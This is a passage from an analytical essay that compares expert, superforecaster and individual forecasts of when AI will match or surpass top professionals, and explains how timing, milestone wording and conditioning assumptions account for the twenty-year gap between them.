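All these forecasts are much earlier than those of a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when the panel expected AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens by 2100. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests.

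| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of experts | April–May | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if this century |
| Panel of superforecasters | April–May | The same | Median 2047, if this century |
| Clark | May | Builds its successor without people | At least 60% by end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown |
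| Lifland and colleagues | November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 30% by end of 2027 |
| Valentine | November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 20% by end of 2027 |
| Patel | November | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |

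### Where the twenty-year gap comes from

The panel's medians are about twenty years later than the dates that Lifland and colleagues now consider likely, partly because the panel answered half a year before METR's assessment. In April, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was mid-2030. He had also put a 60% chance on superintelligence following within three years, so at the time he would probably have expected Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about 2033. The polling date therefore accounts for roughly five of the twenty years.

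Differences between the milestones explain less of the gap between the forecasts than one might expect. A Superhuman AI Researcher need not be able to do the work of lawyers or accountants, so comparing forecasts for it with the panel's dates is misleading. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a much closer match. It is harder to achieve than the panel's AI in one respect, because it must equal the best experts and not just the 90th percentile. It is easier in another, because it must do so only at virtually all tasks, while the panel's AI must succeed in every occupation. Small changes in wording have moved survey medians by decades before, so these differences could still matter more than they seem to.

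The conditions also differ. Lifland and colleagues assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, while the panel assumed only that the milestone arrives this century. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a long slowdown caused by regulation or war. Her overall median is then the date by which she would be 71% confident that the milestone had arrived if there were no slowdown (0.5 divided by 0.7). If her late tail is as long as Lifland's was in August, allowing for a slowdown could make her median many years later. The panel's condition makes its medians earlier, because it excludes cases where the milestone never arrives or arrives after 2100.

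Timing, wording and conditions could together explain perhaps half of the gap. The rest probably comes from disagreement about the premises, mainly about whether today's methods can take AI from AI research to every other kind of intellectual work. Tadepalli observes that people with long timelines usually dispute this step. They expect AI to need data from other fields that it can't collect quickly, however good it is at AI research. METR's assessment covers only AI research, so it gives them little reason to change their minds.

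In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast it will get there. A panellist who answers 2050 can agree with Kokotajlo about where AI is heading but still reject premise 5, or think that premise 3 holds only after several more discoveries.

The gap is much smaller among the people who published in November. Valentine's 20% and the top of Lifland and colleagues' range, 65%, are for the same milestone and almost the same deadline, and both forecasts came after METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown, which could explain part of the difference. Most of the difference probably comes from how much they each trust the figure of 1.7, and how quickly they expect an AI that is superb at AI research to become equally good at everything else.
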